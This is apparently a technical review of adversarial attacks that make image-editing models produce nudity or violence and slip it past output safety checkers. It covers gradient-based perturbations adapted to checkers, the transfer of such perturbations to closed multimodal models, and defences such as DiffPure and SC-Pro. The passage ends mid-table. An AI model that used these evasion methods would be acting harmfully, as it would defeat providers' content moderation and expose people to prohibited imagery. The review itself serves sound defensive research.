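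An attacker with the weights of every stage can account for these losses. A small change δ to the upload changes the output by about KMLδ, where L, M and K are the Jacobians of the encoder, the denoising stage and the decoder. The gradient of the checker's score s with respect to the upload is then LᵀMᵀKᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the gradient with respect to the output. This gives more weight to patterns that the generator passes on to the checker. Suppose pattern A would lower the score by 10 and pattern B by 4 if they arrived intact, but the generator passes on only 5% of A and 60% of B. A then lowers the score by 0.5 and B by 2.4, so the gradient through the whole chain favours B, although the checker's gradient alone would favour A.

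Some evidence that generators weaken perturbations comes from work on protecting photographs. To stop editing models from altering their pictures, photographers can perturb them before publishing. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) names the denoising ability of diffusion models as one difficulty with this defense, and reports that the protection weakens substantially on editing models other than the one used to compute it. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), running a protected picture through a different generative model before editing made it largely editable again.

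Zeng and colleagues tested more directly whether the attacker has to account for denoising. They trained a network to alter uploaded images so that an editing model would produce nudity when given a harmless instruction. When the training used only the encoder and decoder, the attack worked 19.0% of the time on InstructPix2Pix, which edits a whole picture by instruction, and 41.5% on a masked editor from the Stable Diffusion family. When the training also included the denoising stage, the rates were 81.5% and 82.5%. The two versions also had somewhat different training targets, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

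However, a version that used gradients through the whole chain to compute the perturbation directly, without the trained network, reached only 18.5% and 55.0%. On InstructPix2Pix, it did no better than the version that ignored denoising.

### An attack on the output checker

In *MMA-Diffusion* (CVPR 2024), Yang, Gao and colleagues tried to hide prohibited edits from Stable Diffusion's built-in checker. They had white-box access to the editing model and the checker. They openly asked for nudity in their instructions, so the perturbation did not have to make the generator produce it. For ethical reasons, they used about 60 pictures of synthetic people. They first confirmed that the checker blocked the unperturbed edits, which excludes ordinary false negatives from the main result. They then used gradients through the generator to adjust each uploaded picture and bring the edited version's similarity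 scores below the checker's thresholds.

An attempt counted as successful if the checker accepted the result and human evaluators judged that it showed prohibited content. Six people judged the results independently, and the paper gives the average. Yang and colleagues also tried the same uploads against MultiHeaded and Q16, which they had not used in the optimization. The 95% confidence intervals below use Wilson's method.

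| Checker | One output | 95% interval | At least one of four outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker, white-box | 78.69% | 67–87% | 88.52% | 78–94% |
| MultiHeaded, transfer | 23.64% | 14–36% | 30.91% | 20–44% |
| Q16, transfer | 15.45% | 8–27% | 20.00% | 12–32% |

Yang and colleagues report 60 adversarial images, but their white-box percentages correspond to 48 and 54 successes out of 61. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also used 61 inputs when they retested the attack in *SC-Pro*. The transfer percentages fit a total of 55, although one of them would include a half-success, which could come from averaging. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference of six images. The running text of their paper also swaps the two transfer checkers, so the figures here follow its results table.

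The intervals account only for the random error from drawing a small sample, not for the choice of pictures, which all came from one gallery of generated images.

Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if the outputs were independent. If each output had an independent 78.69% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 99.8% of the time, but the actual rate was 88.52%. For MultiHeaded and Q16, independence would give 66% and 49%, but the actual rates were 31% and 20%. Success evidently depended more on the uploaded image than on the starting noise. This may be partly because a masked editor keeps the area outside the mask, so a perturbation there may not have to survive denoising. The experiment did not measure how much of the effect reached the checker this way.

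The size of the perturbations is also unclear. Yang and colleagues give the budget as 16 under the Euclidean norm, but their algorithm limits the change to each pixel value separately, as a maximum-norm budget would. If the Euclidean reading is correct and pixel values run from 0 to 1, an evenly spread perturbation would change each value by about 4.6 steps out of 255. If the limit is 16 steps for each value, the change could be about three and a half times as large.

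The transfer results need more caution than the white-box result. Park and colleagues ran the same attack and measured bypass rates, but did not have people check whether the output images showed prohibited content. Their rates were 79.24% for the Stable Diffusion checker and 26.23% for MultiHeaded, close to Yang and colleagues' success rates for one output. Their rate for Q16 was 68.85%, more than four times Yang and colleagues' figure. The lack of human checks probably doesn't explain this gap, because it made little difference for the other two checkers. The two groups probably ran Q16 differently, and until that difference is identified, neither number is a good estimate of how well Q16 resists the attack. Neither paper reports how often MultiHeaded and Q16 accept the same edits without a perturbation, so some of the apparent transfer could be ordinary false negatives.

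Yang and colleagues also report success rates of 83.33% and 90.00% on two commercial services, but these figures come from altered prompts and don't measure the effect of pixel perturbations. For each of 30 requests, they submitted ten altered prompts and counted a success if at least one produced the intended picture. The requests covered six kinds of content. For sexual content, only about 4% of the altered prompts worked on one service and 38% on the other.

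### Producing prohibited content and hiding it

Zeng and colleagues' attack, AdvI2I, pairs a harmless instruction with an uploaded image perturbed to make the generator produce something prohibited. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (Wang, Ge and Wang, 2025) describes a similar attack, PReMA, which alters the upload until the output resembles a target picture chosen by the attacker, whatever the instruction asks for. In both attacks, succeeding against the generator is not enough to get past an output checker, because a successful perturbation produces the kind of picture the checker was built to detect.

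The main success rates for PReMA are easy to misread because Wang and colleagues define them as the share of outputs in which a checker detects prohibited content. The 80% rate for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5 means the built-in checker flagged 80% of the outputs, and a service using that checker would have blocked them.

Both groups also made a version that accounts for the checker by adding a penalty for similarity to its concepts. The table shows how often the result was prohibited and still got past the checker.

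| Attack and content | Perturbation ignores the checker | Perturbation adapted to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| AdvI2I, InstructPix2Pix, nudity | 18.0% | 70.5% |
| AdvI2I, masked editor, nudity | 10.5% | 72.0% |
| AdvI2I, InstructPix2Pix, violence | 32.5% | 70.5% |
| AdvI2I, masked editor, violence | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| PReMA, masked editor, sexual content | 12.0% | 74.0% |
| PReMA, masked editor, disturbing content | 42.0% | 88.0% |

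The adaptation made AdvI2I only slightly less effective when there was no checker. It produced nudity in 81.5% and 82.5% of cases before the adaptation and in 78.0% and 78.5% after it. Dividing each AdvI2I rate in the table by the corresponding rate without a checker gives the share of prohibited results that got through. This share was between 13% and 41% when the perturbation was not adapted to the checker, and between 90% and 93% when it was. The built-in style of checker therefore gives real protection against an attacker who targets only the generator, but very little against one who has the checker's weights.

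The rows for violence and disturbing content are weaker evidence than the others that the attacks deceived the checker. Stable Diffusion's checker has no concept for violence, so unsurprisingly, 42% of PReMA's outputs were disturbing and passed without any adaptation. The checker did stop more than half of the violent results in the AdvI2I experiments. The likely reason is that the uploads came from a collection of suggestive photographs, and the checker may have reacted to the bodies in them.

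Zeng and colleagues used automated detectors to judge AdvI2I's results. They counted an image as nudity if NudeNet found any of several exposed body regions, including a bare male chest, which many services would allow, and they used Q16 to detect violence. Wang and colleagues asked six people instead, because they thought a generated picture might itself be adversarial and mislead a detector. Their sample appears to have been only 50 pictures, which gives 95% intervals of about 6% to 24% for the 12% result and 60% to 84% for the 74% result. The effect of the adaptation is still far too large to be chance.

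AdvI2I's 200 test cases reused photographs from its training, paired with instructions in new combinations. With no safety checker in place, the share of outputs with nudity fell from 81.5% to 68.5% on InstructPix2Pix and from 82.5% to 76.0% on the masked editor when the photographs were entirely new.

The main AdvI2I experiments allowed perturbations of up to 64 steps out of 255, eight times the limit in the tests of guard models. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the limit to 32, the adapted version's success rate against the checker fell from 72.0% to 61.0%. PReMA's published algorithm sets no limit on the perturbation, although Wang and colleagues describe the changes as visually imperceptible. They had to shorten the denoising run because computing gradients through many denoising steps takes so much memory.

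Zeng and colleagues found much better transfer between checkers than Yang and colleagues did. Perturbations adapted to one detector succeeded 72.0% of the time against it and 66.5% of the time against another version built on a smaller CLIP encoder. These two detectors are closely related, whereas MultiHeaded and Q16 differ from the Stable Diffusion checker in both training data and decision method. The 66.5% rate therefore gives little reason to expect the same success against an unrelated checker.

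How well an attack transfers to another generator may depend partly on what that generator can draw. AdvI2I's success rate fell from 82.5% on the masked editor used to train the attack to 34.0% on Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers had filtered explicit material from the model's training data. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the filtering explains the drop, although the two models also differ in other ways. If they are right, the result supports Rando and colleagues' argument for cleaning the training data.

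### Noise, purification and adaptive attacks

A provider can also process an upload before the generator receives it. The simplest method is to add random noise to try to mask the perturbation. Purification adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. *Fragile by Design* (2025) explains that this is meant to move the image closer to ordinary, unperturbed images. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffPure has become the standard purification defence for images.

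Neither added noise nor DiffPure did much against AdvI2I. Noise reduced the attack's rate of producing nudity from 81.5% to 64.5% on InstructPix2Pix and from 82.5% to 70.0% on the masked editor. When Zeng and colleagues included noise in the attack's training, the rates under noise were 73.0% and 72.5%, only 5 or 6 points below the adapted attack's rates without noise. DiffPure reduced the rate on the masked editor from 82.5% to 72.5%, but that attack had not been adapted to purification. The rate would probably fall less if an attacker trained against DiffPure.

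Zeng and colleagues attribute this resilience to the trained network, which they contrast with perturbations that simply add noise to a picture. Their comparison does not support this very well, because the version that ignored denoising also used a trained network, and DiffPure reduced its rate proportionally more, from 41.5% to 33.5%. The large perturbation budget may matter more, since purification has to preserve an upload's visible content and a change of 64 steps can be fairly visible.

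All of these figures count prohibited outputs before any safety check, so they do not measure whether noise or purification helps the checker catch them. That would be the main benefit against MMA-Diffusion, where the instruction already produces the prohibited content, so a defence that destroyed the perturbation would leave the checker with a picture it normally blocks. Zeng and colleagues also did not test JPEG compression.

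Park and colleagues tested a defence called SC-Pro against MMA-Diffusion. SC-Pro generates the picture 16 times with slightly different inputs, runs the checker on every version and refuses the request if too few pass. Varying the starting noise reduced the bypass rate for the Stable Diffusion checker from 79.24% to about 55%. Varying the encoded upload reduced it to 18.03% or 8.20%, depending on how the system chose the variations. These results agree with those from Yang and colleagues' repeated attempts. The attack tolerates new starting noise fairly well but depends on a precise pattern in the upload.

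Those attacks were not designed to get past SC-Pro. Park and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, which looks for a perturbation that works on average across the random variations. It got past SC-Pro at most 13.11% of the time when the defence used the same kind of variation as the attack. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the adaptive attack mostly failed to find working perturbations. Even without SC-Pro, the same perturbations got past the ordinary checker only 6.56% or 40.98% of the time, compared with 80.33% for the plain attack. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive attack is hard to converge.

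The optimization worked better in the parallel experiment with altered prompts, where the adaptive attack raised the bypass rate under SC-Pro from 18.33% to 59.80% with one kind of variation and from 22.50% to 51.67% with the other. Attacking prompts is different from attacking pixels, but an operator should not assume that the 8.20% would hold against a competent adaptive attack on images.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, sets a better standard for such experiments. The attack runs through the defence, using approximate gradients for steps that have none. The researchers then run it for longer to see whether it has stopped improving. They also check that the defended system's accuracy does not rise as the perturbation budget grows. A larger budget can only help a properly optimized attack, so rising accuracy would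 mean that the defence was obstructing the gradients and that the attack had missed effective perturbations.

Even if SC-Pro passed such a test, it would refuse more harmless edits and require more computation. On the Stable Diffusion checker, varying the encoded upload cut the share of harmless edits accepted from 97.81% to between 85% and 87%, so roughly one in seven would be refused. Park and colleagues chose the threshold to keep this share above 85%. The 16 generations also multiply the computation needed for every request. A version that uses a faster generator for the extra pictures reduced the time from 65 seconds to 2.5, but it works only for pictures generated from text, because Park and colleagues had no comparably fast model for editing.

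## Experiments that optimize the noise and the latent

Someone who runs the generator can change the starting noise or the latent directly, without uploading an image. Developers already do this to make generators safer, optimizing the noise or latent to improve a safety classifier's score. Their experiments provide most of the evidence on whether this optimization removes prohibited content or only hides it from the classifier.

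### Distance in the noise and distance in the picture

A small change to the finished latent can alter visible content once the latent is decoded. A change to the starting noise also passes through every denoising step, so it can alter the composition, the pose or the number of people in the picture.

The starting noise of the first Stable Diffusion models consists of 16,384 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its Euclidean length is nearly always close to √16,384 = 128, and two independent draws are typically about √(2 × 16,384) ≈ 181 apart, whether they lead to similar pictures or very different ones. A budget of 181 would therefore let an experimenter replace a picture with almost any other that the generator makes from the same prompt. A much smaller budget may keep the scene intact, but the experimenter has to check this by looking at the decoded pictures.

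### Two ways to lower a score

Let s(x) be the checker's score for a picture x, and let h(x) be 1 if the picture actually shows prohibited content and 0 otherwise. The objective of a search over the starting noise r is to minimize s(D(G(r))), where G is the denoising stage and D is the decoder. This objective does not include h. The scores below are invented, and the checker blocks at 0.5.

| Picture | Prohibited content | Score | Decision |
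|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.92 | Blocked |
| B | No | 0.08 | Delivered |
| C | Yes | 0.08 | Delivered |
| D | No | 0.70 | Blocked |

Suppose the search starts from image A, which contains prohibited content. It can reach B by removing that content, or C by keeping it and changing details that the checker misreads. Both score 0.08, so the score doesn't distinguish the result a safety engineer wants (B) from the one an attacker wants (C). If the search starts from D, the falling score looks like an improvement even though the image was already harmless.

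The outcome depends partly on the other terms in the objective. Safety methods often include one that keeps the picture close to the prompt. If a user requests prohibited content, removing that content makes the match worse, while exploiting an error in the checker does not, so this term favours C.

A second classifier can often distinguish B from C, provided that it does not make the same errors as the first.

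### Prompt-Noise Optimization

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of search as a defence. The program generates a picture and scores it with Q16. If Q16 classifies the picture as unsafe, the program follows the gradient back through the whole generator, adjusts both the noise and the prompt embedding, and generates the picture again. The loss is 5 − 5f, where f is Q16's estimated probability that the picture is safe. The program adds a penalty for noise that no longer looks random, because the generator produces poor pictures from such noise.

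The sampler in these experiments adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, so the search adjusts 50 × 16,384 = 819,200 noise values, more than the 786,432 pixel values in the finished picture. The search requires white-box access to the generator and the classifier, and it stops once Q16 assigns the picture at least a 50% probability of being safe. An attacker's calculation would look much the same, apart from the freedom to change the prompt's embedding.

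Peng and colleagues tested the method on 331 prompts that an existing benchmark had rated as especially likely to produce inappropriate pictures. For comparison, they had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate ten pictures for each prompt and kept the safest. Q16 flagged 43% of these, but only 1% of the optimized pictures. They also had four open vision-language models, but no people, judge the pictures. At least two of these models flagged 31% of the comparison pictures as inappropriate, and 5% of the optimized ones.

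The panel therefore confirms most of the improvement. But Q16 flagged more pictures than the panel before optimization and fewer afterwards. At least 4% of the optimized pictures, about 13 of the 331, must have passed Q16 even though the panel flagged them.

Some of these may be like picture C. Others may be ordinary false negatives, since Q16 and the panel also differed widely on pictures from other safety methods. For one method, which erases concepts by editing the generator's weights, Q16 flagged 80% of the pictures and the panel flagged 25%.

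The panel's results make it unlikely that most of the gain comes from exploiting Q16's errors, but Peng and colleagues go too far when they argue that the results rule out overfitting to Q16. A cross-check supports the weaker conclusion. When the researchers optimized against MultiHeaded instead, Q16's rate fell from 43% to 10% and the panel's from 31% to 7%. The method also worked on a larger generator, SDXL, where Q16's rate fell from 91% to 15% and the panel's from 86% to 17%.

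The evidence is weaker for nudity. In the researchers' own test, Q16 caught only 26% of explicit pictures, so a low Q16 rate means little for this category. They trained a better classifier and optimized against it. The flagged share for sexual prompts fell from 69% to 2%, but they measured this with the same classifier. The panel's published results combine all categories, so they give no separate figure for nudity.

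The method takes about as long as generating ten pictures, but it runs only when Q16 flags the first attempt. Harmless prompts are almost unaffected. For the difficult prompts, the pictures match the request less well, and the CLIP score falls from 27.26 to 23.89. In one published example, the method turned a train covered in graffiti into one without any.

### What the noise can do alone

To find out which components mattered, Peng and colleagues ran a version of their search that changed only the starting noise and left the prompt unchanged. Q16 flagged 20% of the results, compared with 3% when the search changed only the prompt's embedding and 1% when it changed both.

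Their explanation is that the prompt mostly determines what a picture depicts, while the noise determines how the generator renders it. For small changes Δc to the prompt's embedding and Δτ to the noise, the loss is approximately

L ≈ L₀ + g_c·Δc + g_τ·Δτ,

where g_c and g_τ are the two gradients. To reduce the loss by R through the prompt alone, the embedding has to move by at least R/‖g_c‖. If the noise contributes a reduction of r, the embedding has to move by only (R − r)/‖g_c‖. The combined search can therefore stay closer to the user's request. When the prompt plainly describes prohibited content, however, g_τ is usually small, because new noise gives another version of the same subject.

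The noise-only search, which used the classifier's gradient, also did little better than repeated random draws. Q16 flagged 73% of pictures when the researchers generated one per prompt. When they generated several and kept the safest, the figure fell to 43% with ten pictures, 26% with thirty and 23% with forty. The search reached 20% after an average of about 28 rounds per prompt, and each round takes more computation than a plain generation.

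Trying new random noise also has limits, because some prompts evidently produce pictures that Q16 flags whatever the noise. If each picture had an independent 73% chance of being flagged, all ten would be flagged for only about 4% of prompts, but this happened for 43%.

The pictures from the noise-only search matched their prompts almost as well as the originals did, with a CLIP score of 26.66. This would be expected whether the search had found harmless versions of ambiguous requests or had left in prohibited content that Q16 no longer detected. The panel's results could have helped to decide between these explanations, but Peng and colleagues report only Q16's results for this experiment.

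### Safety scores as rewards

Developers can also use safety scores for training, which avoids a new search for each picture. Han and Lee (2026) do this in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*. They leave the generator's weights unchanged and train a small control network beside it, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Every few denoising steps, this network chooses a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the system suppresses the part of the predicted noise that leads towards prohibited content.

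The network needs to know where the picture is heading before the picture is finished. The system therefore estimates the final latent from the current noisy one, z_t, and the predicted noise ε:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε) / √ᾱ_t,

where ᾱ_t describes how much of the original signal remains at that step. A small classifier, the probe, scores this estimate without decoding it into pixels. At the end, the reward combines the finished picture's visual quality, its match with the prompt and a penalty for prohibited content.

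The penalty comes from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The paper names the OpenAI model as text-moderation-latest, an older text model, but does not explain how it scored images, so part of the reward is unclear. Han and Lee evaluated the results separately with Q16, which was not used in training. They did not use human judges.

The table compares the two defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Peng and colleagues, "before" means the safest of ten ordinary pictures. The adversarial prompts come from earlier attacks on image generators, and the second row is based on only 50 of them.

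| Study and prompts | Optimized classifier | Flagged by it, before and after | Separate judge | Flagged by judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, ordinary | Q16 | 43%, 1% | Panel of four models | 31%, 5% |
| Peng and colleagues, adversarial | Q16 | 76%, 0% | Panel of four models | 56%, 8% |
| Han and Lee, ordinary | NudeNet and OpenAI | 41%, 21% | Q16 | 43%, 20% |
| Han and Lee, adversarial | NudeNet and OpenAI | 49%, 17% | Q16 | 51%, 18% |

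In Han and Lee's study, the improvement was as large when measured by the separate judge as by the classifiers used for the reward, so there is no sign that the control network learned to exploit those classifiers' errors. This is probably because the network could choose only the strength of a fixed kind of correction, whereas Peng and colleagues' search could adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers separately. The restriction also seems to limit the benefit, since about a fifth of the pictures still counted as prohibited.

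Peng and colleagues found that Q16 classifies nudity poorly, so this confirmation is again weakest for sexual content. The comparison with other defences is also close. An existing method, SAFREE, had the same 21% on ordinary prompts. Another table in Han and Lee's paper gives their method 19% on what appears to be the same test, and this two-point discrepancy is as large as most of the method's leads over SAFREE.

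Han and Lee also attacked their own system. Partway through generation, they replaced a harmless prompt with a prohibited one and added a small perturbation to the latent. Without the defence, the share of prohibited pictures rose from 44% to as much as 72%. With the defence, it rose from 19% to between 28% and 48%, and was highest when the attack came late and left few steps for correction. They changed the prompt and the latent together, so the result does not show how much the perturbation contributed.

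That perturbation was meant to raise the finished picture's prohibited-content score, which should make the picture easier for an output checker to catch. Another version raised the final score while lowering the probe's reading during generation. The probe's false-negative rate rose from 4% to 13%, and Q16 flagged 31% of the finished pictures. When the attack accounted for the whole control system, the false-negative rate was 17% and Q16 flagged 35% of the pictures.

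These results come closest to evasion by latent optimization, but the attack evaded a monitor inside the generation process and did not hide the finished picture from a later check. It also required access to the latent during generation, which users of hosted services do not have.

### A precedent from object classification

Researchers had already optimized noise to cause errors in classifiers that name the object in a photograph. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adversarial Content Attack. The method finds noise from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce a given photograph, then adjusts that noise until a classifier mislabels the result. The researchers used white-box access to one classifier to make the pictures, then tested them on others. They report that the attack outperformed earlier ones by an average of 13.3% to 50.4% on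 normally trained classifiers and by 16.8% to 48.0% against defences.

They argue that such pictures transfer well because they still look natural and combine changes of shape, texture and colour. A faint pixel pattern may exploit a peculiarity of one network, while a change in visible features can affect any network that relies on those features. If this also holds for safety checkers, an evasion found by optimizing the latent could work against a second checker more often than a pixel perturbation would. The second checker would then be less reliable as an independent test, because it might accept picture C for the same reason as the first.

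Results from object classification can't establish the size of this effect, because an object classifier fails if it assigns any wrong label, while a safety checker fails only if it accepts something it should block. Adversarial Content Attack also assumes that a small enough change to the noise preserves the content. A dog with a different coat is still a dog, but a similar amount of change to a prohibited picture could remove whatever made it prohibited.

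### Checking neighbouring versions

Park and colleagues developed SC-Pro, a defence that exploits the fragility of many evasions by checking 16 slightly varied generations instead of one. It refuses the request unless the share of accepted versions exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the defence accepts a picture only if at least 12 of its 16 versions pass. If each version passes independently with probability 0.5, the request succeeds 4% of the time. If the probability is 0.9, it succeeds 98% of the time. The defence therefore stops evasions that work only at a precise point, but not those whose nearby versions also pass. It also refuses a harmless picture if about half of its versions are blocked.

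Park and colleagues also tested SC-Pro on pictures generated from text. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the system varied the prompt's embedding. Each cell gives the rate without SC-Pro, then with it. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion are automated attacks that alter the prompt. The human-written prompts have sexual themes.

| Checker | Harmless requests refused | SneakyPrompt, bypass rate | Human-written prompts, bypass rate | MMA-Diffusion, bypass rate |
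|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.3%, 11.3% | 67.3%, 18.7% | 48.7%, 12.3% | 30.3%, 2.8% |
| MultiHeaded | 1.2%, 2.5% | 63.0%, 38.7% | 50.8%, 24.5% | 19.5%, 6.3% |
| Q16 | 8.5%, 14.0% | 72.7%, 53.2% | 83.8%, 74.5% | 82.2%, 64.3% |

With the built-in checker, SC-Pro stopped between 81% and 97% of the attempts, but refused about one harmless request in nine. It helped much less with Q16, presumably because Q16 misses so much nudity that most neighbouring versions pass as well. It was also weaker on SDXL, where 45.5% of the SneakyPrompt attempts still got through with the built-in checker. These are all bypass rates, and nobody checked whether the accepted pictures showed prohibited content, so some may have been harmless.

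SC-Pro reduced the bypass rate of the human-written prompts by three quarters, even though no program had optimized them against the checker. It apparently detects pictures close to the checker's threshold, whether or not an attack put them there.

Varying the prompt's embedding worked better than varying the starting noise, which missed 30.5% of the SneakyPrompt attempts. Adding noise to the finished picture missed 37.0%. This order fits Peng and colleagues' account of what the prompt and the noise control. Adding noise to the finished picture takes far less computation, though, because it requires no further generations.

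The faster version of SC-Pro, which generates the varied pictures in a single step, saves most of the computation but is less dependable. Combined with the built-in checker, it let through 54.8% of the human-written prompts, compared with 48.7% for the checker alone. The one-step generator probably produces less harmful pictures for some prompts than the generator whose picture the user receives.

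The adapted attack on prompts, which raised the bypass rate under SC-Pro to about 60%, also got past the ordinary checker more often, 93.1% of the time compared with 67.3% for the plain attack. Park and colleagues describe their defence as still effective and point out that finding 200 such prompts took seven days on one graphics processor. That much computing time would discourage casual users. But the experiment shows that the evasions are fragile partly because of how the earlier attacks searched for them, and that it is possible to find more stable ones by searching for them.

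### The missing experiment

No published study appears to optimize the starting noise specifically to get prohibited pictures past an output checker, although very recent work may exist. Peng and colleagues' noise-only search shows that the calculation is feasible, but not how often the accepted pictures would still be prohibited.

A convincing study would compare the optimized noise with an equal number of random draws, since forty random draws without optimization produced a picture that Q16 accepted for 77% of the prompts. It would also need people to judge the results, because a classifier could miss the same content as the one under attack. Even a good judge makes errors, and the researchers would have to correct for them.

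Few attackers have both the access and a reason to run such a search, but a developer could accidentally cause the same problem by training a generator against the checker that will later inspect its pictures. The share of blocked pictures would fall, partly because the generator had learned to draw prohibited content in ways the checker misses. Testing the pictures with a second checker that was kept out of the training, as Han and Lee did with Q16, can reveal this, but only for content that the second checker recognises.

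## Transfer from open classifiers to closed ones

Because providers of hosted generators keep their checkers' weights private, an attacker who needs gradients has to rely on transfer from an open model.

Discussions of transfer often conflate three claims about a perturbation computed on one open checker: that it also fools another, that it makes a closed multimodal model describe the wrong picture, and that it makes a commercial moderation service accept a picture it should block. The third claim matters most here. A study can establish any one of these without establishing the other two.

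### Why two models make the same mistake

The simplest reason for transfer is a shared encoder. Many checkers compute a score s(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ is a pre-trained image encoder and h is a small classifier on top. If two checkers use the same φ, a perturbation moves the embedding identically in both, and only h differs. This is why Croce and colleagues could get most explicit pictures past LAION's detector using only the gradients of φ. Sharing is common among open models. Qu and colleagues attacked four CLIP-based classifiers, and LLaVA also uses CLIP to extract image features.

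When the encoders differ, transfer depends on how far their gradients agree. Suppose an attacker takes a small step of Euclidean length ε against the gradient g_A of an open checker A. The score of a closed checker B then changes by about

−ε‖g_B‖cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g_A and B's own gradient g_B. A step against g_B itself would have changed the score by −ε‖g_B‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. For two unrelated directions in a picture of 150,528 values, cos θ is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.003, and the perturbation does no better than noise. A cosine of 0.1 still looks small, but it gives the attacker about 39 times the effect of noise.

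Overlapping training data can raise the cosine similarity between the gradients of an open classifier and a closed one. If networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn some of the same ones. An attacker can favour these shared patterns by computing one perturbation against several open models at once, because the parts that suit only one model partly cancel.

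Detectors of AI-generated images resemble safety checkers in design. *RAID* (2025) computed perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested them on the other six. The perturbations generally transferred better between detectors with similar architectures. Those from the CLIP-based detectors transferred strongly, while those from two detectors of other designs succeeded at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time.

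Transfer also depends on the kind of mistake a perturbation is meant to cause. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that perturbations meant to make a model disobey its instructions transfer unreliably, while those that make it misrecognise a picture transfer much more consistently. A safety checker that accepts a prohibited picture has usually misrecognised it, so attacks on safety checkers usually belong to the kind that transfers more consistently.

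### What weakens transfer

Most checkers first shrink the picture to a fixed size, which averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose a perturbation moves each value up or down by 8 steps, independently of the others. The average of a block of 16 values then typically moves by only 2 steps, while the shrunken picture still looks much like the original because neighbouring pixels are alike. Compression and smoothing also remove fine patterns. An attacker who knows the processing can allow for it, but a closed service need not disclose it.

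Transfer also depends on the closed checker's threshold, which the attacker can't see. If a perturbation lowers the checker's score from 0.90 to 0.40, the picture passes when the provider blocks at 0.5 but not when it blocks at 0.3. An attacker with white-box access would see how far the score still was from the threshold and keep adjusting the perturbation.

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, cite earlier experiments in which transfer also fell substantially when the two models differed in the source of their training data, their architecture or the balance between classes. Text in the picture makes transfer harder too, because multimodal models read it. For medicine packets with prominent lettering, Zhang and colleagues needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 instead of their usual 8/255.

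### Between open checkers

Shi and colleagues found the lowest transfer rates, at most 3.7%, in tests of four guard models. These rates are for harmless pictures wrongly flagged, whereas defeating a safety checker requires the opposite error, in which a harmful picture passes. Shi and colleagues also had no reason to seek transfer, because their imagined attacker is a company that sabotages a rival's service and would prefer that its own guard model stay unaffected.

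Attacks that get prohibited pictures accepted as safe transfer at widely varying rates. Yang and colleagues' MMA-Diffusion succeeded 15% to 24% of the time against two checkers that were not used to compute it, and Zeng and colleagues reached 66.5% between two closely related checkers. This pattern is consistent with the shared-encoder explanation. But each attack was adapted to a single checker, so the low figures do not show how well dissimilar checkers would resist a perturbation computed on several models.

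### Closed models that describe images

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on closed multimodal models, which used five open encoders. The researchers altered one photograph in each of 1,000 pairs until the encoders represented it much like the other, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Each closed model then described both pictures, and GPT-4o scored how similar the descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success.

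The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a range from 67.2% to 82.2%. An automated judge can count failed attacks as successes, but chance agreement is unlikely to explain much of this result, since the weakest older attack in the same comparison scored only 0.1%.

The researchers had chosen some of the attack's settings by trying them on these same six models. In August 2026 they ran a cleaner test on five newer models, where the average was 66.7%. They also prove that matching the pictures part by part should transfer better than matching every part with every other. The proof assumes that bringing corresponding parts closer together also helps on the closed model, so it doesn't explain why the two models should agree.

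The models described ordinary photographs and had no policy to apply, so their wrong descriptions were not wrong safety decisions. Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. Zhang and colleagues perturbed photographs of ten public figures, each towards the other nine, producing 90 pictures with a perturbation budget of 8 steps out of 255. The four multimodal models they tested, not all of them closed, failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%.

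The higher figures are for untargeted errors, in which a correct answer changes to any wrong one. A safety checker can make such an error and still block the image, for example if it mistakes nudity for violence. The attacker needs the checker to answer "safe", and neither experiment on descriptions measures how often an attack would produce that answer.

### What happens when a provider replaces its model

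Closed models change every few months, so a published success rate may describe a system that no longer exists. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia and colleagues ran the same method on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it succeeded 21.9% and 28.5% of the time. The set-ups differed, so the newer models may not explain the whole drop.

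Newer models are not always harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) presented an earlier version of Jia and colleagues' method. After a simple defence had processed the pictures, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only 3% of the time against Claude 3.5 and 6% against Claude 3.7. In the 2026 rerun, without that defence, it succeeded 30% of the time against GPT-5.4, 35% against GPT-5.5, 47% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58% against Claude Opus 4.8. The missing defence could explain part of the rise for Claude, but not the fall for GPT, since removing a defence should help the attacker.

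The best comparison is within Jia and colleagues' paper, because they kept the pairs, budget and judge the same. The middle column shows the older attack with the best average.

| Older and newer model | Best older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
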